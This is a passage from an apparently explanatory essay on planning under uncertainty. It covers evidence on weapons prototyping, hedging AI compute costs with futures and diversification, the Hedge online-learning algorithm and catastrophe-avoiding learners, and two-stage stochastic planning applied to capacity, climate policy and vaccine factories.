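The programmes with prototypes did worse on every measure, but this does not show that prototypes caused the delays and extra costs. Managers may have built prototypes mainly for the most difficult programmes, which would probably have run late anyway. A useful prototype can also make a programme look worse by revealing a serious problem after officials have set the budget. The cost of fixing it then counts as cost growth, even if finding the problem later would have cost more.

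Some of the averages also depend heavily on single programmes, because Drezner gave more weight to expensive ones. Cost growth averaged 27% for aircraft without prototypes and 18% for aircraft with them. Leaving out the F-111 reduces the 27% to 13%, which is below the average for aircraft with prototypes. Most of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. Drezner concluded that the evidence did not support firm rules about when to build a prototype.

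Drezner and Meilinda Huang returned to the question for RAND in 2009 and again found mixed results. They suggested that changing requirements, unstable budgets and immature technology might matter more than whether a programme builds prototypes. Hampson (2016), in *Prototypes and Programs*, reports that in RAND's research, large programmes with less mature technology did seem to benefit from prototyping. This fits Nelson's conditions, since such programmes have the most to learn.

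Congress was more confident, and in 2009 it required major weapons programmes to have at least two contractors build competing prototypes before full development began, unless officials granted a waiver. It repealed the requirement in 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later examined 22 programmes, of which 17 had built prototypes before full development. GAO's *Weapon Systems* (2017) reports that managers of many of the 17 learned whether their technology was mature, what the system might cost and whether the planned performance was realistic. These findings come from programme documents and interviews with officials, so they are better evidence of what managers learned than of how much it was worth.

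In *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, Fast (2016) compared 28 programmes subject to the 2009 law. Thirteen built early prototypes, eight received waivers, and seven neither built them nor received a waiver.

| Group | Programmes with cost data | Cost per weapon fell | Cost per weapon rose | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototypes | 11 | 8 | 3 | −21.3% to +3.0% |
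| Waiver | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.7% to +1.2% |
| No prototypes and no waiver | 7 | 4 | 3 | −9.6% to +21.2% |

Fast concluded that early prototypes reduce costs. The figures are encouraging, but they measure how far costs moved from an estimate made at the start of full development, after the prototypes had been built. A prototype could therefore have led to a more realistic estimate, and so a smaller overrun, without making the weapon any cheaper. The groups are also small, and officials did not assign programmes to them at random.

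The influence of selection is clearest in the waivers. Six of the eight went to programmes that had reduced their technical risk by using mature technology or lowering their requirements. Costs barely changed in the four waived programmes with data, perhaps because there was little left to discover. For one of these, a rescue helicopter, officials estimated that two competing prototypes would cost $725 million and bring benefits of only $12 million. GAO questioned whether some programmes had estimated the benefits properly, but prototypes this expensive do not meet Nelson's condition that a prototype be cheap compared with the whole system.

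### Experiments with designers

In an experiment, researchers assign the prototyping method, so a project's difficulty cannot influence which method is used. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel prototyping leads to better design results, more divergence, and increased self-efficacy*, asked novice designers to create web advertisements. Some received criticism after each prototype, while others made several prototypes before receiving any.

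The advertisements from the parallel group attracted more clicks and received higher ratings from experts. Independent raters also found the group's prototypes more diverse, and its members reported a larger increase in confidence. A later experiment, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, found similar advantages for parallel work in an engineering task. Its participants were largely unaware of these benefits when asked afterwards.

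These results may seem to conflict with the models, in which a sequence gives the designer more chances to learn. One explanation is that designers who receive criticism of a single idea tend to refine it, while those with several ideas can compare them and are less attached to any one. This would be an example of the learning between simultaneous projects that Scherer described. The parallel group in Dow and colleagues' experiment also received criticism at several points, so it combined the two methods. The experiment therefore supports developing several ideas before the first feedback, but not building everything at once and then choosing.

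It is uncertain how far the findings apply to larger projects. The designers in the advertising experiment were beginners, and their prototypes were cheap and quick to make. An aircraft company has experienced engineers, and each extra prototype may cost it millions of dollars. According to the engineering study, research on more complex problems is needed. In software, a well-known 1984 experiment by Barry Boehm and colleagues addressed a different question, comparing prototyping with writing detailed specifications.

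### Problems that appear only at full scale

A prototype is cheap because it leaves things out. Drezner describes it as less than a complete system and focused on the riskiest parts. Of the 125 weapon prototyping efforts that Drezner could classify, only 42 built a full system. The others tested part of the system or a single subsystem. Such tests can show that each part works, but not that the parts will work together. Prototypes can also miss problems that depend on size or long use. Scherer, replying to Klein, said that weapons developers usually learn late how reliable a system will be.

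A successful small prototype can give false confidence when a project's main difficulty appears only at full scale. Suppose the 180-or-40 project has only a 40% chance of returning 180. Investing 100 would lose 4 on average, so the investor should decline. If a small prototype would work whether the project is good or bad, its success should not change that estimate. But an investor who takes it as raising the chance to 80% will expect to gain 52 and go ahead, and will still lose 4 on average. Developers of large AI models run a similar risk when they rely on small training runs.

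Hidden problems also reduce the value of building several prototypes. In Nelson's example, let s be the chance that a design that looks good in testing turns out to be poor at full scale, when it is too late for the air force to switch. The expected cost is then 90 + 20s with one prototype and 88 + 32s with two at once. The second prototype stops saving money when s reaches 1/6, because the air force is paying to choose between designs that it cannot tell apart. The danger is greater if every design has the same hidden problem, because all the prototypes may then test well and the air force will have no better design to turn to.

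Software and systems integration are common sources of such problems. Fast found that programmes that built no early prototypes had often counted neither among the critical technologies they needed to test. One of these programmes, the new ground control system for GPS satellites, had the largest cost increase in the study, 21.2%.

A more complete prototype would reveal more, but it may be too expensive where it is most needed. *A Prototype Strategy for Aircraft Development* (Perry, 1972), another RAND study, cites the B-70 bomber and the C-5 transport as aircraft so large that almost any other way of reducing the uncertainty is likely to be better than building a prototype. Perry also thought that engineers should use analysis and smaller tests to find out whether a technology can work at all before building a prototype, and use the prototype to resolve uncertainties they have already identified.

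Adding more to a prototype can also make its results harder to use. In 1951, the US Navy built the XF10F, a fighter whose wings could change their angle in flight. The wings worked as intended, but the designers had also added a new control system so bad that the aircraft flew terribly and the programme failed. Perry concluded that side issues should not dominate a prototype. Hampson similarly advises testing a few critical technologies, in conditions as realistic as possible, without yet committing to production.

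In *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, Thomke and Bell (2001) therefore let the developer choose each test's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the real product and its use, along with the number and timing of tests. A developer can eliminate bad designs with cheap, simple prototypes, then pay for a more realistic one before the largest commitment. In the project with a 40% chance of success, the small prototype is worth nothing because it works whether or not the project would succeed. A full-scale test that is right 80% of the time in either case would be worth up to about 18.

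## Hedging against an uncertain outcome

Sometimes a planner has to act before tests or prototypes can show which outcome to expect. A hedge can then limit the damage if the main plan does badly. In finance, "hedge" usually has the narrower meaning of a second position that tends to gain when the first loses, so the gains from the two must have negative covariance.

Suppose an AI company will rent computing power next year, and the rent will be either $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. The company could respond in four ways:

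- It could hedge with futures, which are contracts that settle the difference between a price fixed today and the market price on a later date. With a fixed price of 100, the futures bring in 20 if the rent rises and cost 20 if it falls.
- It could diversify, which means spreading resources over several bets whose results do not move closely together. Here it would move half of the work to a second kind of chip, with a rent that is just as uncertain but independent of the first.
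- It could buy insurance, a contract that compensates the holder for a specified loss if that loss occurs. This policy covers any rent above 100.
- It could buy an option to rent at 100, whatever the market price.

The insurance and the option each cost 10, which is the average amount they pay out.

| Response | Cost if rent falls | Cost if rent rises | Result if the company cancels the work and rent falls | Result if it cancels and rent rises |
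|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 100 | 100 | −20 | +20 |
| Diversify | 80 or 100 | 100 or 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Insure | 90 | 110 | −10 | −10 |
| Buy an option | 90 | 110 | −10 | +10 |

The insurance and the option give the same result unless the company cancels the work. If it cancels, it has no loss for the insurer to cover, but it can still use the option to rent at 100 and sublet at 120. The futures become a bet on the rent, because the company no longer has the exposure they were meant to offset. A writer for the Society of Actuaries (2021) calls insurance and hedging "fundamentally different forms of risk transfer".

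Insurance and futures also depend on different people to carry the risk. Insurers pool many risks that are largely independent, as an economics textbook from McGraw Hill explains. An insurer could pool the risk of fires at data centres, but a rise in computing prices would hit all its customers in the same year. A futures market instead needs traders with opposite exposures. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that a policy group told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that computing has such traders. Data-centre operators lose money when rents fall, and AI developers pay more when the price of using models rises.

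### How much to hedge

A futures contract rarely follows the exact price that a company pays, so the company has to decide how much of it to buy. Let S be the change in the company's own cost and F the change in the futures price for the same amount of computing. Their standard deviations are σS and σF, and their correlation is ρ. If the company buys h units of futures for each unit of computing it needs, its net cost changes by S − hF, which has a variance of

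σS² − 2hρσSσF + h²σF².

This is smallest where its slope with respect to h is zero, which gives the minimum-variance hedge ratio:

h* = ρσS/σF.

At h*, the variance is σS²(1 − ρ²), a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance. The following figures use a standard deviation of 20 for the company's cost and 25 for the futures price.

| Correlation | Best hedge ratio | Standard deviation with the best ratio | Standard deviation with a ratio of 1 |
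|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 17.3 | 22.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 32 |

Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 60% of the original standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation takes a correlation of about 0.87. At a correlation of 0.5, a company that hedged its whole need one for one would face more risk than a company that did nothing. *Diversification, hedging, and “pacification”* makes the general point that neither diversification nor hedging alone guarantees a lower standard deviation.

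The formula also ignores the cost of the hedge. Chen et al. (2003) point out that the minimum-variance ratio leaves out expected return. It is therefore the right ratio only for someone who cares only about variance, or when the futures have no expected gain or loss.

### When the hedge and the exposure come apart

The basis is the gap between a futures price and the price a particular buyer or seller faces, and basis risk is the danger that this gap will change. A wheat farmer far from the contract's delivery point, for example, gets less protection from a futures hedge than one nearby.

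Basis risk is a serious problem for computing. The American futures exchange operator CME Group planned to launch two contracts in October 2026, each representing a month's rent for one model of Nvidia chip, the H100 or the B200 (CME Group, 2026). A company's own rent could move differently from the index behind either contract, because rents vary with the chip, the location and the terms of the contract, and many large customers negotiate privately. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that a cash-settled contract is much less useful for managing risk if the settlement price is unreliable.

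The contracts missed their launch date. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that they would not be approved in time, and the CFTC extended its review to 9 November. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that in late October exchanges were still preparing to launch and the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its consultation. Futures on the chips themselves would be even harder to design. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that a new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip named in a one-year contract might be obsolete by delivery.

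A hedge can also fail because the other party cannot pay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, investors in bundles of mortgages relied on guarantees from other firms. A textbook from Saylor Academy describes how, when the mortgages defaulted, the guarantor lacked the money to pay, and firms that had counted on the payments defaulted in turn. The guarantee had looked sound while few mortgages failed, but the mass defaults it was meant to cover also ruined the guarantor.

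### Why adding more bets stops helping

Diversification has the same weakness. Suppose a planner divides a fixed sum equally among n bets, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the total contains n terms of σ²/n² for the bets themselves and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ²/n² for the pairs. These add up to

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

More bets shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first one unchanged. If σ is 20, the standard deviation falls as follows.

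| Number of bets | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 10.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 |

With a correlation of only 0.25, ten bets achieve most of what any number could.

Engineers call the extreme case common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose a hospital keeps backup generators beside a river. In an emergency, each has a 10% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and there is a 2% chance of a flood that stops them all. With n generators, the chance that all of them fail is

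0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ.

The chance that every generator fails is 11.8% with one generator, 3.0% with two, 2.1% with three and still 2.0% with ten. An engineer who assumed that generators fail independently would use the 11.8% rate to estimate a 0.16% chance of losing all three, about a thirteenth of the true figure.

The hospital would do better to move a generator than to buy more. If it had two and put one on higher ground, the chance of losing both would be 1.2%, which is lower than the chance of losing all ten if it had ten beside the river. For the same reason, a company that builds prototypes in parallel would do better to choose designs that are unlike each other.

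### Why pay for a hedge?

The futures in the first example cost nothing on average, but most hedges cost something because whoever takes over the risk wants to be paid for it. A planner who cares only about expected results might therefore seem to have no reason to buy one.

The usual reason to hedge is that the planner values something other than money, and each extra dollar buys less of it than the last. Suppose a company has a budget of 200 and spends whatever is left after rent on research, and the value of the research is proportional to the square root of the spending. If the rent is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the company spends 120 or 80 on research, which on average produces as much as spending 99 for certain. The company should therefore pay up to about 1 to fix the rent at 100. If the rent could instead be 20 or 180, research spending would be 180 or 20, which on average produces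 as much as spending 80 for certain, and the company should pay up to 20. The hedge is about twenty times as valuable when the swing in rent is four times as large, so it makes sense to hedge large risks and ignore small ones.

A hedge that prevents ruin can be worthwhile even for someone who only wants to maximise expected money. Suppose the company has 110 in cash, cannot borrow, and will earn 150 from the work if it can pay the rent. Without a hedge, it makes 70 if the rent falls and has to abandon the work if the rent rises, so it makes 35 on average. If it uses futures to fix the rent at 100, it makes 50 for certain. The futures have an expected gain of zero, but they add 15 to the expected profit because the company never has to give up profitable work. If it had only 95 in cash, hedging would be a mistake, because it could not pay the fixed rent of 100, while without the hedge it could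 still pay if the rent fell.

Some also argue that hedging frees capital that a company would otherwise hold in reserve. In Treasury & Risk (2006), the economist Robert Merton proposes that companies transfer to others every risk in which they have no natural advantage, such as supplier delays and lawsuits. He argues that this could double or even triple a company's ability to invest in its main business, though this is a claim about what is possible, not a measured result. In Kutler (2026), the trader Don Wilson similarly expects hedging to lower the cost of capital for computing. Wilson has an interest in this because his firm, DRW, backs the company that publishes the indexes for CME's contracts.

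Compounding growth is a more debatable reason to hedge. Suppose a company reinvests everything, and each year its capital either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average growth is 5% a year. But one good year and one bad year multiply the capital by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical company shrinks by about 5% a year. Typical growth roughly equals average growth minus half the variance. A hedge that fixed growth at 3% would lower the average but raise the typical result.

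| After 20 years, starting from 1 | Average capital | Median capital |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hedge | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| With the hedge | 1.81 | 1.81 |

A few very successful runs raise the average, as with the biased coin in Haghani and Dewey's experiment, so a planner who cares only about the average amount of money should still refuse this hedge.

### Does splitting effort waste it?

A different objection to hedging with effort instead of money is that two half-sized teams may achieve less than one full-sized team, and at least one of the smaller teams may be working on the wrong idea.

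Suppose a planner has one unit of effort to divide between two approaches, exactly one of which will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If the benefit equals the effort spent on the right approach, concentrating and splitting evenly both yield 0.5 on average, and splitting removes the risk without lowering the average. If returns diminish, so that the benefit is the square root of the effort, concentrating still yields 0.5 on average, but splitting yields √0.5, or about 0.71. If returns increase, so that the benefit is the square of the effort, concentrating again yields 0.5 on average, but splitting yields only 0.25. The objection to splitting is therefore right when returns to effort increase and wrong when they diminish.

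Diminishing returns do not always justify an even split. If one approach has an 80% chance of being right, and the benefit is again the square root of the effort, the best plan puts about 94% of the effort into that approach and 6% into the other. The expected benefit is then 0.82, compared with 0.80 for putting all the effort into the likelier approach and 0.71 for an even split.

Many real projects have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. A team learns nothing until it can afford its first experiment, and the hundredth member of a large team may add little. If each approach needs at least 40% of the budget to produce any result, the planner can fund two, but splitting the money equally among three would produce no results. A company choosing how many lines of AI safety research to support faces the same problem.

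### Hedging without probabilities

A planner who makes the same kind of decision many times can hedge without knowing any probabilities or correlations. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the idea with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet for him. He wants to divide his stake among them so that he ends the season almost as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend.

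Their method, the Hedge algorithm, gives each of N strategies a weight, usually the same at the start. In every round, it divides the resources in proportion to the weights. Each strategy then suffers a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm updates its weight:

new weight = old weight × β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and three strategies with equal weights lose 0, 0.5 and 1. Their shares of the resources change from a third each to 45%, 32% and 23%. If the same losses occur again, the shares become 57%, 29% and 14%. As long as β is above zero, no strategy's share ever reaches zero, so one that starts badly can recover.

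The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single strategy. Freund and Schapire limit it by following the sum of the weights, which starts at 1. Whenever the algorithm loses a lot, the sum must shrink a lot, because the strategies with large weights have done badly. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best strategy. Putting the two facts together gives

algorithm's loss ≤ [best strategy's loss × ln(1/β) + ln N] / (1 − β).

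This holds for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent who knows how the algorithm works.

The remaining choice is β, usually written as e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) show the trade-off with a simple bound on regret over T rounds, ln N/η + ηT/2. A low rate makes the first term large because the algorithm is slow to leave bad strategies, and a high rate makes the second term large because it overreacts to single rounds. A sharper analysis, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) cites, sets η at √(8 ln N/T) and guarantees that

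regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 strategies and 1,000 rounds, the total regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Freund and Schapire's original bound is about 0.070 per round. The learning rate is then about 0.14, so the maximum loss in a round cuts a strategy's weight by about 13%. Increasing the number of strategies to 1,000 raises the limit only to 0.059 per round, but 10 strategies over just 10 rounds raise it to 0.34. The guarantee is therefore strong for a long series of small decisions but nearly useless for a few large ones.

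Always backing the strategy with the best record offers no such protection. *Adaptive Hedge* (2011) notes that the regret of this method can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. If two strategies take turns failing, it can back the wrong one nearly every time and lose about 1,000 over 1,000 rounds, while each strategy alone loses about 500. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) explains that no method can improve on the rate at which Hedge's regret grows in the worst case. A planner who does not know the number of rounds in advance can get the same rate by lowering η over time.

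The bound compares the algorithm only with the best strategy on the list, so if all the strategies are bad, the algorithm will do badly too. More seriously, the bound assumes that later rounds can make up for any loss. A total regret of 34 could come from 34 rounds in which the algorithm lost everything at stake and the best strategy lost nothing. That may be acceptable for small bets, but not if one such loss is fatal.

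Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. They instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. With an average risk of 0.034 per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds would be practically zero. A 95% chance of survival requires a risk of about 0.00005 per round, more than 600 times lower. For irreversible damage, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for total regret that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This is stricter than Hedge's bound, which only ensures that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

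Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, the learner must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If how the mentor acts is simple enough to learn, though, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help can fall towards zero. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. It experiments only when it can be sure that a mistake would not be catastrophic. Otherwise it abstains, giving up any possible gains in the most unfamiliar cases.

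## Choosing a first step that can be corrected later

A company can hedge by adding a second position, such as a futures contract, to its main plan. Planners also use "hedging" to mean changing the plan itself, so that corrections after the first step are affordable whichever forecast turns out to be right. That first step may not be the best one for any single forecast.

Recourse is the corrective action still available after the uncertainty has resolved. The online NEOS Guide's *Stochastic Linear Optimization* explains it with a choice today, a random event overnight and a correction tomorrow. In symbols, the planner looks for the first step x that minimises

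c(x) + E[Q(x, D)].

Here c(x) is the cost of the first step, D is the uncertain event, and Q(x, D) is the cost of the cheapest correction after that event. The planner can solve this two-stage problem by backward induction.

### How much capacity to build

Suppose a company must meet all of next year's demand, which will be 50, 100 or 200 units with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Capacity for one unit costs 1 now, or 3 if the company waits until it knows the demand, because it then has to build in a hurry.

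| Built now | Cost if demand is 50 | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 200 | Expected cost | Expected cost if late capacity costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 185 | 320 |
| 95 | 95 | 110 | 410 | 162.5 | 230 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 160 | 220 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The most likely demand is 50, but a company that builds 50 will pay 25 more on average than one that builds 100. Building 95, the average demand, is better than building 50 but not the best choice.

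The value of the stochastic solution is the expected gain from planning for the whole range of outcomes instead of treating the average as certain. The term comes from Birge's *The value of the stochastic solution*, and "stochastic" means involving chance. In this example, the value is 162.5 − 160 = 2.5. It differs from the value of perfect information, which is 160 − 95 = 65, because a company that knew the demand in advance would pay only 95 on average.

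The company should add a unit now if the late price, multiplied by the chance of needing the unit, is more than the price today. Each unit between 50 and 100 has a 50% chance of being needed, so it saves 1.5 on average and costs 1. Each unit above 100 has only a 20% chance of being needed and saves 0.6 on average, so the company should build 100. If late capacity costs 6 instead, each unit above 100 saves 1.2 on average, and the company should build 200. The value of the stochastic solution then rises to 30.

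With these probabilities, building 100 is the best choice for any late price between 2 and 5. The best choice also depends on whether a large first step can be undone. If the company could resell spare capacity for more than half of what it paid, it should build 200 even at a late price of 3.

### A plan that no forecast would suggest

In the capacity example, the best choice happens to match one of the forecasts. Higle and Wallace, in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, describe a furniture company whose best choice matches no forecast. A desk brings a profit of $17.60 and a table $12.20, while a chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10. Demand for all three may be low, middling or high, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

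Whichever forecast the company believes, its best plan is to make as many desks and tables as it can sell, and no chairs. Planners often use sensitivity analysis, changing the forecast to see whether the best plan changes. Here the test is falsely reassuring. A company that ignored the uncertainty and made 150 desks and 125 tables, the average demand, would expect a profit of $4,165. Its average profit would actually be $865, because it would often have furniture left over.

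If the company has to make everything before it knows the demand, its best plan is 50 desks and 110 tables. This plan uses the low forecast for desks and the middle one for tables, and it earns $1,142 on average. The value of the stochastic solution is therefore $277, almost a quarter of that profit.

The company can do better still if it has to buy only wood and labour in advance. It should buy enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand turns out to be low, it should make 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs. The chairs sell for less than they cost to make, but the company has already paid for the materials and labour, so the $2,000 from selling them reduces its loss from $2,650 to $650. This plan earns $1,730 on average. As Higle and Wallace point out, the chairs give the company a fallback that lets it buy more at the start. No plan for a single forecast includes a chair, so the company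 would never find this fallback by testing those plans one by one.

Planning for the average is sometimes good enough. Lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, cover a textbook problem about a farmer dividing land among three crops. The value of the stochastic solution, which is the expected profit gained by planning for several possible outcomes instead of the average, is 1,150 on an expected profit of 108,390, or about 1%. The extra analysis is more useful when corrections are expensive, or when correcting a mistake in one direction costs much more than correcting one in the other.

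### Near-term climate policy

Governments have to decide how much to cut emissions now, before they know how much they will eventually need to cut them. The *Working Group III* report from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, therefore focuses on the best near-term course instead of the best plan for the next hundred years.

Manne and Richels (1992) pioneered this approach in *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*. According to Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, they assumed that governments would later learn which of three targets they had to meet, with a 60% chance of no limit on emissions and 24% and 16% chances of two different required cuts. They then calculated the best emissions path to follow until governments learned the target. Ha-Duong objects that this method does not separate the effect of hedging from the effect of changing the average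 target. He suggests comparing their path instead with the best path for a government that knew from the start that it faced the average target. The capacity example compares building 100 with building 95 in the same way.

In 2004, Gary Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger studied a similar choice in the journal *Science*. They gave climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, a 30% chance of being 1.5°C, a 35% chance of being 2 or 3°C, and a 35% chance of being between 4 and 9°C. They assumed that governments would set a carbon tax in 2005, learn the true figure in 2035 and then adjust the tax. They found that if governments did nothing for those thirty years, some temperature targets would become impossible to reach. Wesleyan University's *Economics Professor Concerned with the Climate* reports that they suggested starting at $10 per ton of carbon,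 or about 5 cents on a gallon of petrol, and raising the tax every year. Yohe compared this to buying insurance.

Yohe (2007), in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, later used the same odds and the same version of DICE, an economic climate model, to estimate the value of being able to adjust.

| Policy from 2005 | Change in 2035 | Average net value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
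| Average of the best policies for each climate sensitivity | None | 97 |
| Best policy, given that governments can adjust it | Adjust to the true climate sensitivity | 118 |
| Keep greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million | None | −1,807 |
| Aim to keep warming below 3°C | Adjust to the true climate sensitivity | −535 |
| Aim to keep warming below 3°C | Drop the target and adjust | 106 |

Comparing the first two policies shows that being able to adjust is worth about $21 billion. The gain is much larger for a government that wants to keep warming below 3°C. A fixed limit of 550 parts per million would be enough if the climate sensitivity were 3°C, but on these odds it has a 35% chance of failing, and it requires unnecessary emissions cuts if the sensitivity is low. The adjustable policy meets the target in every case and costs less than a third as much.

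The last policy shows what the hedge costs. A government that spent thirty years preparing for a 3°C limit, and then found that it did not need one, would end up with $106 billion instead of $118 billion. It would have paid $12 billion to keep the target within reach.

Yohe acknowledges that these figures depend on the model and leave out many other uncertainties. They also assume that scientists will learn the exact climate sensitivity by 2035 and that governments will respond at once. If either happened late, the chance to adjust would be worth less. The negative values in the table arise because the model's estimates of climate damage are too low to justify a 3°C limit. The argument for the limit is that there might be a dangerous threshold, which those estimates do not include.

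Researchers also disagree about how large the hedge should be, partly because both spending and warming are hard to reverse. In one earlier model that Ha-Duong reviewed, uncertainty raised the best rate of emission control by about 50%. In others, the prospect of learning favoured smaller cuts at first, and in another it made little difference for the first 20 to 40 years. In his own calculations, the option value of early cuts was usually positive and about half as large as their opportunity cost. Yohe's *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences* (1996) supports a modest hedge. Even a very small chance of high climate sensitivity combined with high damages justified a somewhat higher carbon tax, and the increase was larger than the probability alone would suggest.

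### Vaccine factories built before the trial results

A vaccine maker normally waits for trial results before it builds a large factory, because most of the money would be wasted if the vaccine failed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, waiting did far more harm than usual. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) put the monthly toll at 300,000 deaths and about $500 billion in lost output. They calculated how much capacity governments should have paid for while the trials were still running. In their main case, early construction makes vaccines available three months sooner. Governments can still build more after approval, but people go without vaccines until the new capacity is ready.

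Their model allows for the possibility that vaccines fail together. As of August 2020, they assumed a 90% chance that a Covid-19 vaccine was feasible at all, an 80% chance that a well-established technology would work, an 80% chance that the particular version of it would work, and a 50% chance that an individual vaccine in the last phase of trials would succeed. Multiplying these gives such a vaccine a 29% chance of success. An RNA vaccine, a type regulators had never approved for use in people, had a 22% chance. Because of the first assumption, no number of candidates could raise the chance that at least one would succeed above 90%.

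With odds like these, the best plan for the United States was to back 27 vaccine candidates, with enough capacity to make 462 million courses a month (a course is all the doses one person needs). That was more than one a month for every resident, but on average only 98 million would come from vaccines that worked. The expected benefit was $923 per person and the cost $170. For the whole world, the figures were $137 and $37. Spending half as much would still have brought $109 per person in benefits, since the first few candidates add most to the chance of at least one success.

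Ahuja and colleagues then compared this plan with what governments had done.

| Capacity built before approval | Courses from approved vaccines (billion) | Benefit compared with building none ($ billion) | Projected end of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, recommended | 1.05 | 557 | March 2021 |
| United States, actual | 0.45 | 390 | July 2021 |
| United States, none | – | – | October 2021 |
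| World, recommended | 7.12 | 2,749 | October 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 | 1,606 | June 2022 |
| World, none | – | – | September 2022 |

By this estimate, the early factories were worth $1.6 trillion to the world, and the recommended plan would have added another $1.1 trillion, much more than the plan was likely to cost.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of building early, because more vaccines worked than the model predicted. By early 2021, only one that had received substantial investment had definitely failed. The Australian government had agreed to pay $1 billion for 51 million doses of it, but it caused false positive HIV tests. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the world may have been lucky, or that they may have underestimated the chances of success. When they halved each candidate's own chance of failure, the best plan for rich countries included about a quarter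 less capacity, though still far more than those countries would need if every vaccine worked.

The dates in the table are projections from early 2021 that assume factories would deliver on time. Pfizer had expected to supply 40 million doses in 2020 but supplied only half of that. Many experts also thought the industry could not expand much faster, in which case one country's order would mostly have taken vaccines from another. The estimated net benefit to the world is about twice as large if supply can grow easily.

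Companies had little reason to build this much capacity themselves. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that raising the world's capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to society but would have brought manufacturers only about $30 billion in revenue. They therefore recommend that governments pay most of the cost of factories in advance, whether or not the vaccine succeeds. They would have companies pay the rest, so that those with no realistic chance of success do not apply.

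### Planning without agreed probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, which people often cannot agree on. Two methods developed largely at RAND start instead by looking for ways a plan could fail.

The first is assumption-based planning, which Dewar divides into five steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable (some plausible event could break them). For each of these, they choose signposts, which are warning signs that the assumption is failing; shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold; and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. According to RAND's summary of the book, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

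Suppose the company in the capacity example builds 100. Its plan assumes it can buy more capacity later at a price of 3. A signpost might be a lengthening queue at its supplier. A shaping action might be to help a second supplier enter the market, and a hedging action might be to buy a site with room for expansion. The company could also pay its supplier to guarantee that price. If late capacity would otherwise cost 6, the guarantee would reduce the expected cost from 200 to 160, so it would be worth up to 40. Dewar's method would lead the company to consider such a guarantee, but the company would still need probabilities to work out how much to pay for it.

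The second method, robust decision making, uses computers to test a plan against a very large number of possible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its purpose as making better decisions without better predictions. Analysts look for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan fails. Planners can then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

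*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates a closely related approach with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The planners wanted at least a 95% probability that the reservoirs would fully meet demand in any year. They calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs fall short. This divided all possible climates into those too dry for the existing system and those wet enough. The planners did not need a detailed climate forecast to find the dividing line.

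### Whether the probabilities are only hidden

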